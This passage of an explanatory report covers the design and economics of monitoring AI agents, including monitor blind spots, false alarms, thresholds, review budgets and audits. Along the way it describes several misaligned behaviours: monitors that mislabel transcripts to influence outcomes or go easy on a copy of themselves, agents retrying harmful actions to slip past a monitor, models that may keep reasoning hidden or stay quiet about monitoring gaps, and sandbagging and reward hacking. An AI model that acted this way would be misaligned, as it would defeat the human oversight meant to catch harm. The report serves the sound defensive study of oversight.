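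As a remedy, the researchers had one model list the relevant facts in neutral language and a second model judge only the list. For Sonnet 4.5, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most of the violations, even above 50,000 tokens. It also stopped the refusals over split payments, although the neutral wording sometimes hid what was wrong with the payments. But the researchers wrote separate instructions for each violation, telling the first model what sort of fact to look for, and a monitor in a real pilot would rarely have that help. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder cases, so splitting up the work does not make every cheap model good enough.

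Anthropic found a similar but uneven effect with Opus 4.6. On a difficult public benchmark, recall fell from 87% to 63% when 200,000 harmless tokens came before the test transcript, and to 32% when another 200,000 followed it. Anthropic considers the last case less realistic because its monitor runs many times during a session. On the company's own test set, recall was 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens in front. Because these figures measure only recall, a monitor that flagged every long transcript would score well. The monitor flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, which suggests that it was not flagging transcripts indiscriminately, but that figure does not separate long transcripts from short ones.

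### A monitor as strong as the agent

A monitor as strong as the agent, such as a second copy of the same model, would close the gap in understanding, but the two would be more likely to fail together. Suppose an agent deletes a folder called "old_results" because it assumes from the name that nobody needs it. Even with no intention to deceive, a second copy may well make the same assumption, and it may favour the agent's work simply because it would have done the job the same way.

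A monitor might also be lenient on purpose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. The scenarios were contrived and high-stakes, but they show that a capable model can misuse the job of judging. Anthropic tested whether a model would be lenient towards a copy of itself by giving the monitor tempting opportunities to overlook the copy's bad behaviour, and found nothing concerning. But the tests were small, another Claude model did most of the grading, and Anthropic thought the model-written scenarios were probably not very realistic.

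A weaker monitor from the same developer has some of these problems too. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts produced by earlier models, so it may have picked up some of their habits. In about 8% of its reinforcement learning tasks, the code that scored its attempts mistakenly had access to its written reasoning, which might teach a model to keep things out of that reasoning. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6, the model that monitored it. Anthropic does not know how much difference this made.

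### Making the errors differ

One way to reduce shared blind spots is to use a monitor with different training from the agent's, ideally from another developer. Their errors should then overlap less, although developers train on much of the same public text. Telling the monitor that the agent is different is a poor substitute, because a prompt cannot change how either model was built or trained. The standard instructions in Yang and colleagues' study told every monitor that the agent had different training data and a different architecture.

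The operator can also give the monitor different information. Auto mode, which by default uses one fixed model for its checks, withholds the agent's own explanations from the monitor. Anthropic's internal system has one monitor that reads only the agent's latest output and another that also reads what led up to it. Both ran on Opus 4.6 in April, but by August, according to ai.rud.is, the second ran on Opus 4.8, so the two now use different models as well.

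A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches harmful actions the first one misses. In the invented pilot, suppose the second monitor has the same error rates as the first. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 2.9% of harmful actions, or about one every two weeks. If they miss exactly the same actions, about three a week will still go undetected. If their false alarms are unrelated and a person reviews every action that either monitor flags, the review work rises from about 70 hours a week to 136.

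Human reviewers can catch shared errors, but only if some of what they read comes from random samples or simple text searches rather than from the monitor.

### Anthropic's basis for trusting its tools

In February, Anthropic wrote that it trusted the Claude models that scored its alignment tests mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output. Opus 4.5's good behaviour in real use gave it some further assurance. In April, Anthropic reported tens of hours of similar review, with a substantial minority of the transcripts chosen without relying on a model's scores. Researchers found few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering.

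That review focused on the monitoring of training and the scoring of tests. To assess the monitor that watches agents at work, Anthropic relied more on trials with known harmful transcripts and on what the monitor caught in practice. The monitor caught several of the most important dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's internal use, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. It also flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but a later filter kept both from reaching a reviewer. Anthropic thinks this happened because the filter prioritized more serious risks. According to thezvi, filtering in August cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

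The newest model mostly does not assess itself, since earlier models do the scoring and monitoring. Opus 4.5 helped assess Opus 4.6, which then monitored Mythos Preview and graded some of its tests. But a blind spot shared by all three could go undetected at every step, and a few dozen hours of human reading offers little protection against one that rarely shows up.

Other parts of the case depend directly on the model under assessment. Anthropic knows of gaps in its monitoring that an agent could in principle exploit. It thinks Mythos Preview would not exploit them, partly because the model did not mention them when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses. A model that knew about the gaps and kept quiet would have given the same answer. Anthropic argues more broadly that its models are not yet good at hiding what they do. According to thezvi, the August report concedes that many of its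 other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

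## False alarms and where to set the threshold

Companies filter their monitors' flags because most of the flags are false. When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more harmful actions, so the right setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Why most flags are false

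In the invented pilot, the monitor flags about 417 actions a week, of which about 17 are harmful, so its precision is 4%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the monitor's error rates. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Harmful flagged actions make up b × r of all actions, and harmless flagged actions make up (1 − b) × f. Therefore:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

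With b = 0.0002, r = 0.83 and f = 0.004, this is 0.000166 / (0.000166 + 0.003999), or about 4%.

A flag is still informative, but the odds that an action is harmful are very low before the check, at 1 to 4,999. A flag multiplies them by r/f, or about 207, which brings them to roughly 1 to 24.

| | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented pilot | 17 | 400 | 4.0% |
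| Recall raised to 100% | 20 | 400 | 4.8% |
| False positive rate halved | 17 | 200 | 7.7% |
| False positive rate cut to a tenth | 17 | 40 | 29% |
| Harmful actions ten times rarer | 1.7 | 400 | 0.4% |

Perfect recall would barely improve precision, because nearly all the flags come from harmless actions. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, reviewers would check almost as many flags and find one harmful action in about 240. So precision falls when the agent behaves better, even if the monitor hasn't changed. An operator that tracks only precision could wrongly conclude that the monitor is failing when the agent has become safer.

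The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result without considering how rare the thing being tested for is. Stefan Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this idea to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

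Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them intrusions, which is the same base rate as in the last row of the table. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only 2% would be real. He concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed intrusions do. He doubted that existing methods could reach one in 100,000 while still catching most intrusions. The pilot's monitor has a false positive rate 400 times higher than one in 100,000.

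Axelsson expected the problem of false alarms to get worse, because faster computers would produce more logs without a matching rise in break-ins. That reasoning doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because the same agents produce both the harmless and the harmful actions. Doubling their use could double both and leave precision unchanged.

The same arithmetic makes the actions that a monitor allows look very safe. In the pilot, 99.997% of them are harmless. But if the monitor flagged nothing, the figure would still be 99.98%, so such a high percentage is almost no evidence that the monitor works.

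### What a false alarm costs

Reviewing 400 false alarms a week at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. If each review costs $15, the false alarms cost $6,000 a week, and the company spends about $375 on reviews for every harmful action its monitor flags. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, it would spend about $3,600 for each one flagged. This is probably one reason OpenAI puts several automated layers ahead of its human responders.

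A false alarm can also delay the agent. If a blocked action has to wait for a person, the delay is the ten minutes of review plus the time the case spends in the queue.

After a false alarm, the agent may abandon a legitimate step or replace it with a worse one, so some work is lost altogether. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) cites research in which a model accurately predicted agents' failures, yet its interventions could lower their success rate. Even a correct warning can do harm if the interruption disrupts the agent's work.

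Too many alarms can also teach people to ignore them. Axelsson argued in the journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that a security officer would stop taking mostly false alarms seriously, even with enough time to check them all. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations and other industrial plants. He judged from these that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false, a much lower share than the pilot's 96%.

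Finally, users can switch the checks off. Claude Code has a setting that skips every permission prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. The company built auto mode for people who would otherwise use that setting, and a monitor that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for them. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully.

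False alarms can reduce the number of harmful actions a monitor catches, because users may respond by turning it off. Suppose an operator lowers the threshold and recall rises from 83% to 93%. If the extra false alarms lead one user in nine to turn the monitor off, the gain disappears, assuming harmful actions are spread evenly among users.

### How false alarms add up over a session

A false positive rate per action can sound much lower than it feels to a user. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n harmless actions is:

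1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At 0.4% per action, a session of 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. Gao points out that without assuming independence, the chance of a false alarm in a session could be anywhere between f and n × f, or between 0.4% and 80% here. If missing context makes the monitor block the same step repeatedly, fewer than 55% of sessions would have a false alarm, but the affected sessions would tend to have several.

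Suppose the pilot's 100,000 weekly actions come from 500 sessions of 200 actions each. If each flag halted the session and errors were independent, false alarms would stop about 275 sessions a week. A task that needed 1,000 checked actions would finish less than 2% of the time. Restarting would not help much, because each attempt would face the same odds. To keep false halts to 5% of the 200-action sessions, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.026%, a sixteenth of the pilot's.

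If the agent can retry, the same 400 errors add about 400 steps spread over the week. Anthropic says that without retries, even a 0.4% false positive rate would be a serious problem on long tasks.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If the monitor's misses were independent, an agent that could try three versions of a harmful action would get at least one past it 43% of the time, compared with 17% for a single attempt. The real increase is probably smaller, since a monitor that flags one version will often flag the next. A limit on repeated blocks caps the number of attempts.

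A monitor that judges whole sessions can have a higher false positive rate and still raise fewer false alarms. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well current models judge whole transcripts collected by the evaluation group METR. When the models wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). In the pilot, a 5% rate would mean about 25 false alarms a week, one for each wrongly flagged session, compared with 400 at the 0.4% rate.

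The harder Hall and Thompson tried to catch every remaining case, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They concluded that the models they tested were not a feasible way to catch nearly all bad behaviour, but were extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

### When to send a case to a person

Suppose an action has a probability p of being harmful, and L is the loss that a person could still prevent by stopping it. If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is p × L. If a person reviews it at a cost of R and catches harm with probability h, the expected cost is R + p × (1 − h) × L. Review is the cheaper choice when:

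p × h × L > R

With R = $15 and h = 0.8, the company should escalate an action that could cause a $10,000 loss if its chance of being harmful is above about 0.19%. For a $300 loss, the threshold is 6.25%. The average flag in the pilot has a 4% chance of being harmful, so it is worth reviewing if the possible loss is $10,000 but not if it is $300. Reviewing an average flag breaks even at a possible loss of about $470, which would rise to about $4,500 if harmful actions were ten times rarer. Using the same threshold for every action would therefore waste reviews on actions that could cause only small losses or miss some that could cause large ones.

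L includes only the loss that review can still prevent. If an agent has already sent a customer list to an outside address, a reviewer may be able to limit the consequences but cannot get the list back. So an action can be worth reviewing before it runs but not afterwards, unless the later review would also prevent a repeat.

The cut-off applies to the least suspicious action that the operator escalates, and average precision can hide how unlikely such borderline actions are to be harmful. In the pilot, about two of the 8,100 actions that auto mode's second pass clears would be harmful, or 0.026%. Under the escalation rule, sending these actions to people would be worthwhile only if each harmful one would cause a loss of more than about $73,000.

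The most damaging actions may warrant review whether or not the monitor flags them. An action that the pilot's monitor allows still has about a 0.003% chance of being harmful, which justifies a $15 review if the possible loss exceeds roughly $550,000. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably from a short pilot, so it is simpler to require a person's approval for the few kinds of action that could do that much damage.

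The rule also assumes that reviewers never stop a harmless action by mistake. If they wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions and each mistake costs $100 in lost work, the average review costs almost $5 more. For a $300 loss, this raises the cut-off from 6.25% to about 8.2%.

Blocking an action and letting the agent retry calls for a different threshold. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, give the standard rule for a system that decides by itself:

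block when p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

If an unnecessary retry costs $1 and a miss costs $300, the monitor should block at any probability above 0.33% but call a person only above 6.25%. Between those two levels, the agent should have to find another way without the monitor interrupting anyone.

All of these rules need the probability that an action is harmful, and a suspicion score usually isn't a probability. A score of 70 out of 100 does not mean that 70% of such actions are harmful. The operator can estimate the probability at each score level by checking how often reviewers confirm harm. But the pilot's monitor would flag only about 133 harmful actions in eight weeks, or 13 if they were ten times rarer. Thirteen cases would be too few for reliable estimates across several score levels and kinds of action.

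### How much a review can cost

Singh and colleagues also calculated a break-even cost, the most a review can cost and still be worthwhile. They divide the value of the errors that review prevents by the number of cases people review. For the pilot, suppose that the alternative is to let all 417 flagged actions run. The break-even cost is then about $319 per review if each harmful action would cause a $10,000 loss, and about $9.60 if the loss would be $300. Of these two cases, a $15 review is worthwhile only when the loss is $10,000.

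The researchers tested their method on 15 datasets of ordinary records, including loan defaults, card fraud and truck failures. Their system decided clear cases itself and passed ambiguous ones to an assumed human expert. As the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50 times that of a false alarm, the break-even cost of a review rose from 0.82 to 4.35 times that of a false alarm.

When the stakes rose tenfold, the amount worth paying for a review rose only about fivefold. This is probably because the alternative system, which used no reviewers, also lowered its threshold as misses became more expensive. An operator will therefore overstate the value of human review by comparing it with doing nothing, and a fairer comparison is with the best automatic rule the operator could use instead.

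Singh and colleagues found savings only when reviewers made errors in fewer than 18% of cases, a limit that depends on the costs they assumed. The pilot's reviewers miss 20% of the harmful cases they review, yet their work is still easily worth $15 a case when $10,000 is at stake. But the study's error rate also includes mistakes on harmless cases. If the pilot's reviewers made mistakes on 18% of harmless cases, they would wrongly stop about 72 legitimate actions a week.

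A pilot should not rely on the study's numbers. The rare class made up 0.17% to 30% of cases in the study's datasets, while harmful actions make up 0.02% of cases in the pilot. The system version with the lowest listed cost passed 72% of cases to people, which would take about 12,000 hours of review a week in the pilot. The listed cost also seems to exclude the reviews.

### Why an average score says little about one threshold

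Developers often summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

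Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the single threshold an operator uses, which is usually set for a very low false positive rate. Suppose one monitor scores half of all harmful actions above every harmless action and the other half above exactly 90% of harmless actions. A second monitor scores every harmful action above exactly 95% of harmless actions. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 0.4%, the first catches half of the harmful actions and the second catches none.

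Gao found large gaps of this kind in monitors that used activation probes, in most cases combined with information from the text. Gao chose thresholds on one set of data to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%, and then measured recall on another:

| What the monitor had to detect | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Requests a model would refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |

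On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions planted in the material they read, one probe had an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Comparing these results somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the AUROC was measured on single attempts and the recall on groups of up to ten attempts at the same task.

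A monitor's AUROC and its performance at the threshold that matters can move in opposite directions. When Gao trained a refusal monitor to do well at low false positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms became less common. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit sharply reduced recall, so the result does not provide a dependable way to train a better monitor.

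Choosing a threshold also takes enough data. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than a limit a, it needs:

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a)

To set a threshold, the method needs at least 29 cases for a 10% limit on false alarms, 59 for 5% and 748 for 0.4%. One of Gao's tests, of an agent that used customer-management software, had only 23 cases, so the method set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms in that test, which is why it had no false alarms. Even 748 actions are not enough if they come from a handful of sessions, because actions within a session resemble one another.

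The guarantee also holds only if later tasks resemble the data used to set the threshold. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. Gao calculated that, for one of the monitors, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The probes were run on small open models, so their recall is a poor guide to what a large model would catch by reading transcripts. But the problems with AUROC and with changing tasks apply to any monitor that produces a score.

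### Uneven false alarms

A monitor can meet a limit on its overall false positive rate and still have a much higher rate in some kinds of work. On AgentDojo, a monitor that read only text flagged two of 75 harmless cases, or 2.7%, within its 5% limit. Both came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to establish the true rate for Slack, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

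Suppose database work makes up 5% of the pilot's checked actions but produces half of the false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate would still be 0.4%, but it would be 4% for database work and about 0.2% for everything else. If errors are independent, a 200-action database session would average eight false alarms, and almost every such session would have at least one. Those users would have the strongest reason to switch the monitor off, and a mistaken deletion by their agents could do the most damage.

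The operator can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of work, but each limit needs its own data. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmless sessions produce a false alarm, the operator needs at least 59 independent harmless sessions for each kind of work. At 25 database sessions a week, collecting them would take between two and three weeks of the eight-week pilot. A kind of work with only five sessions a week would not reach 59 before the pilot ended.

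## Spending a limited budget of human reviews

The invented pilot produces about 417 flags a week, which would take a person about 70 hours to review. Suppose the company can spare only 25 hours a week, enough for 150 reviews. The company has to pick the 150 cases where a review would prevent the most loss, and decide what happens to the rest.

### Ranking cases by expected saving

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, rank cases by how much a review is expected to save. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the budget runs out or the next review would cost more than it saves. For an action that would otherwise run, their formula becomes:

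saving = a × p × L − (1 − a) × (1 − p) × F − R

As in the escalation rule, p is the chance of harm, L is the preventable loss and R is the cost of a review. F is the cost of stopping a harmless action, and a is the reviewer's accuracy. The escalation rule determines only whether a review is worth its cost, but with a fixed budget, how much each review saves also matters.

If a review costs $15 and catches 80% of harm, as in the earlier example, and reviewers stop no harmless actions by mistake, then reviewing an action with a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 loss saves $145 on average. Reviewing one with a 30% chance of causing a $300 loss saves $57. A reviewer who worked through the flags by suspicion score would start with the 30% action, even though reviewing the other saves more.

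Each extra review saves less than the one before because the reviewers have already taken the cases where a review saves more. If some cases take much longer to review than others, the operator should rank all cases by the saving per minute of review.

The ranking depends on how accurate the monitor's probabilities are. Overstating them all by the same factor barely changes the order, but overstating only the low ones moves unlikely, high-stakes cases ahead of cases that more deserve review. Yu and colleagues tested their approach on predictions of whether the Columbia River was too warm for salmon, with the penalty for missing a warm day set at 100 times the penalty for a review. Their risk model ranked errors slightly better than a simple rule based on the classifier's confidence, but its total penalty was 36% higher. It sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simple rule.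 Setting the cut-off for days that looked safe required distinguishing risks of about 1%, and the model had only 1,195 training examples.

The formula also needs a realistic figure for reviewer accuracy. Yu and colleagues show that review increases the number of correct decisions only if the reviewer is right more often than the automatic decision on the same cases. In the river test, the break-even accuracy was about 93%. That figure is based on the number of mistakes, not the losses they cause, so a less accurate reviewer can still be worth having when misses cause large losses. The study used simulated reviewers who were equally accurate on every case, which is unlikely to be true of people.

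Finally, the proof behind the ranking treats each case separately, but an agent that retries the same deletion may produce ten flags that one review can settle. The operator should therefore group related flags before ranking them. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes using automation this way so that its teams don't review identical reports repeatedly.

Reviews can also make later reviews worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled a reviewer who is perfect up to a set number of cases and then becomes less reliable with each further one. With 125 coding-agent actions and a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the result shows that extra reviews could do harm but not at what point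 they would start to. It is still a good reason to put the cases most worth reviewing first, while the reviewer is fresh.

### When the most uncertain case is not the one to review

A monitor that can block actions gives the operator a third option besides reviewing an action or letting it run. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds. In a pilot, the monitor would allow actions below the lower threshold, block those above the upper one and send those in between to a person. Facebook's moderation worked similarly in 2020. Its systems could remove posts that almost certainly broke the rules, while less certain cases went to reviewers.

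Muric and Minton show that, to maximize the number of correct decisions, people should review the cases whose probability p is closest to 50%. Without a reviewer, the system would choose the more likely answer and be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is highest at 50%.

That treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. When their costs differ, the system's best automatic choice has an expected cost of min(p × L, (1 − p) × F), and a perfect reviewer saves that amount minus the cost of the review. If wrongly blocking an action costs $100 and a review costs $15, the thresholds are:

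| Loss if a harmful action runs | Review when p is between | Review is most valuable at |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 15% and 85% | 50% |
| $300 | 5% and 85% | 25% |
| $10,000 | 0.15% and 85% | about 1% |

If an action has a 95% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the monitor should block it without a review. At 50%, the monitor should still block by default, but a review would save $35 on average because the reviewer would sometimes find that the action was harmless. At 1%, allowing and blocking have about the same expected cost, and a review saves about $84 on average. The most uncertain case is therefore the most valuable one to review only if allowing a harmful action costs the same as blocking a harmless one.

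If the agent can easily retry, a wrong block might cost only $1. A $15 review is then never worthwhile as an alternative to blocking, although the operator may still want a person to find out what went wrong. If the system can't block at all, as in after-the-fact monitoring, there is no upper threshold, and cases of near-certain harm become the first priority for review.

Muric and Minton also assume accurate probabilities and perfect reviewers. They applied the method to their company's system for matching records that refer to the same thing, and estimated an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of more than 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of cases. They had no correct answers to check this against, so the estimate relies on the system's own probabilities. In the invented pilot, reviewing 3% of cases would mean 3,000 reviews a week, 20 times the budget.

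### What 150 reviews can find

Suppose the pilot's unreviewed actions go ahead, and its weekly actions divide as follows:

| Group | Actions | Harmful actions | Reviews needed to find one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-scoring flags | 100 | 12 | about 8 |
| Lower-scoring flags | 317 | 4.6 | about 69 |
| Unflagged actions | 99,583 | 3.4 | about 29,000 |

Reviewers who check all 100 high-scoring flags see up to 12 harmful actions. Using the other 50 reviews on lower-scoring flags adds about 0.7. If those 50 went to randomly chosen unflagged actions instead, reviewers would see a harmful one about once every 11 years.

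If the company picked 150 of the 417 flags to review at random rather than by rank, it would see about six harmful actions a week instead of nearly 13. Reviewing them in order of arrival would do no better, unless harmful actions tended to arrive early.

Suppose each harmful action would cost $10,000 and reviewers catch 80% of those they see. The first 100 reviews save an average of $945 each after costs, and the next 50 save about $101 each. Reviewing a random unflagged action would cost $15 and prevent an average loss of 27 cents. If each harmful action would cost only $300, the company should stop after the high-scoring flags, because a $15 review of a lower-scoring flag would prevent an average loss of about $3.50.

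Losses vary within each group, so the company should also look for cases that could cause large losses among the lower-scoring flags. Meta orders its moderation queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Previously, its reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were minor violations or clearly allowed.

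### Reviewing actions that raised no alarm

The arithmetic above implies that the company should never review an unflagged action, a conclusion that depends on the estimate that only 3.4 of those actions are harmful. If nobody reviews them, nobody will notice when the estimate becomes wrong. If the company also uses reviewers' decisions to improve the monitor, the monitor will learn only about the kinds of harm it already flags.

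Tax authorities face the same choice. The US Internal Revenue Service targets most of its audits at suspicious returns, but it also audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). The agency uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, find new kinds of underpayment and train the model that helps select the targeted audits.

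Henderson and colleagues used records from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of total underpayment. Adding a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

If the pilot moved 20 of its 150 reviews from lower-scoring flags to unflagged actions, reviewers would see about 0.3 fewer harmful actions a week. That is a small loss, but 20 reviews spread evenly over nearly 100,000 actions would reveal little.

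Sampling by risk group makes better use of the reviews. Suppose database work makes up 5% of the agent's actions, and a new fault makes 5% of those actions harmful without raising their suspicion scores, which would result in about 250 undetected harmful actions a week. A sample of 20 from all unflagged actions would have about a 5% chance of including one, while a sample of 20 from unflagged database actions would have a 64% chance. The company won't know in advance where a fault will appear, so it should sample most heavily where a miss would do the most damage and keep a few reviews for everything else.

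Sampling some kinds of action more heavily than others distorts the totals unless the operator corrects for it. If reviewers read 20 of 5,000 database actions and find one harmful, the operator counts it as 250 harmful actions. This correction works only if every action had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Henderson and colleagues used it in a method that samples risky groups more often and still gives an unbiased estimate, although the estimate varies more from sample to sample. Meta also raises its sampling rate for some kinds of violation when the context makes them more likely. Twenty reviews a week can expose a large fault in the monitor, but the operator needs far more reviews to show that it misses very little.

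### When flags arrive faster than reviews

If the company keeps every flag until someone reviews it, the backlog grows by 267 cases a week. After eight weeks it reaches 2,136, and a new flag at the back of the queue waits about 14 weeks. By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases handled per week. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that limiting reviewers' hours protects them from overload but does not limit the backlog. The backlog grows indefinitely if, on average, more work arrives than the limit allows.

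Matching the number of flags to the number of reviews isn't enough either, because flags come in bursts and reviewers can't save up their idle time. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, uses a standard queueing formula for the average wait:

W = P / (c × μ − λ)

P is the probability that a case has to wait, c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of cases each can handle per hour, and λ is the number that arrive per hour. With one reviewer handling six cases an hour, the average wait is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. It rises to more than three hours at 95% and more than 16 hours at 99%. These are working hours, so a flag raised on Friday evening could wait much longer.

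Besanson argues that the system should refuse an action if no reviewer answers in time to prevent the harm. In one of his examples, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for ten minutes, then denies it if no reviewer has answered. Allowing the order instead would remove the protection when reviewers were busiest. But if reviewers took 40 minutes on average to answer, a ten-minute limit would deny many legitimate orders, so the operator has to choose the limit and the number of reviewers together.

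The pilot has four ways to bring its queue under control. The figures below aim to keep reviewers busy 80% of the time.

- **Add staff.** Reviewing all 417 flags would take about 87 paid hours a week, three and a half times the current 25.
- **Raise the threshold.** The company could send only the top 120 flags to reviewers and let the rest run. People would then see about 12.3 harmful actions a week instead of 16.6.
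- **Block by default.** The company could review the top 120 and refuse the other 297. This would stop about four harmful actions and 293 harmless ones. If each wrong block costs $100, it is worthwhile only if the average harmful action would cost more than about $6,800. With a $1 retry, the figure falls to about $68.
- **Slow the agent.** At the current flag rate, the agent would have to cut its checked actions from 100,000 to about 29,000 a week.

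The agent could also produce fewer flags for the same amount of work. Besanson suggests telling it the rules in advance so that it plans with them in mind, while still checking every action. Even if this halved the flags, about 208 would remain, more than the budget of 150 reviews.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves that, in its model, the best threshold rises as the queue gets longer, because each new case takes reviewer time and also delays every case behind it. The paper also shows that no threshold will help if the cases that are too risky to let through already exceed what reviewers can handle. Either the queue grows without limit or the operator breaks its own safety standard. The paper's remedies are more reviewers or less incoming work. Blocking by default is another option if the operator can accept the lost work.

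A rising threshold therefore needs a ceiling, so that the system never releases an action above that ceiling just because reviewers are busy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracking how long cases have been waiting. Those records would show a growing backlog well before it reached 14 weeks.

*Queue & AI* (2026) adds a broader test of whether the agent reduces the workload of the people around it. They must spend less time reviewing its work and correcting mistakes that slip through than they would have spent doing the work themselves. If the pilot's agent saves its users 50 hours a week but needs 70 hours of review, it gives an overloaded organisation 20 more hours of work each week.

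### Placing audits in a team of agents

When several agents work together, one agent can build on another's mistake. Auditing only the final result means reading a long record and perhaps redoing most of the work, while auditing every step takes a lot of resources. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which steps to audit. Its auditors are models, but a human review team faces the same problem.

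The method maps which outputs depend on which others. It gives each output a weight equal to the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it, multiplied by the number of outputs it could affect, including itself. For each output, the method then adds up the weights of all the unaudited work that led to it, including its own. The sum of these totals is the team's unchecked exposure. The method repeatedly chooses the audit that would reduce this sum the most, until the budget runs out.

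Suppose four agents work in a chain, A to B to C to D, and all were last audited one round ago. Their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. With no audits, the totals at the four steps are 4, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to an exposure of 30. Auditing A reduces it to 18, auditing B to 16 and auditing C to 21. Auditing B is the best single choice because it also covers A's work and still protects C and D. Auditing D doesn't reduce the exposure, because no other agent depends on D, but the method always audits the final answer.

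To test BRA-Audit, Wang and colleagues made 20% of the agents in each team feed in false or misleading material. On a set of coordination tasks, this cut the average score from 0.816 to 0.441, and the audits raised it to 0.821. A method in which agents inspected one another scored 0.836, but BRA-Audit used 17% fewer tokens.

On 150 hard reasoning questions, the teams scored 92.0% without the attack and 39.3% with it. Auditing restored most of the loss:

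| Share of steps audited | Accuracy under attack | Tokens per question | False alarms without an attack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 76.0% | 6,900 | 0% |
| 40% | 86.0% | 8,180 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 89.3% | 11,310 | 12.0% |

Increasing the share of steps audited from 20% to 40% added ten percentage points, while increasing it from 40% to 100% added only about three and more than doubled the false alarms. On a set of research tasks, auditing every step scored slightly lower than auditing 60% of them.

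Carefully choosing which steps to audit mattered less than auditing a reasonable share of them. Auditing a random 40% of steps gave 82.0% accuracy on the reasoning questions, about nine tenths of the recovery. Careful selection had a larger advantage on the research tasks, with 0.902 against 0.821 for random selection.

The budget in these tests limited the number of audits, regardless of how long each took. A person auditing B would also have to read A's work, and in a large team one well-placed audit could take an entire afternoon. An operator with human reviewers would need to divide each audit's reduction in exposure by its expected reading time. When estimating the possible loss from a flagged action, the operator could also consider how much later work depends on it, since an error in a plan that ten other agents will follow can do more damage than the same error in a final summary.

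## What human reviewers catch and miss

The invented pilot assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the harmful cases they see. People can do much worse than that, depending on the job the system gives them. A monitored pilot can involve people in three roles:
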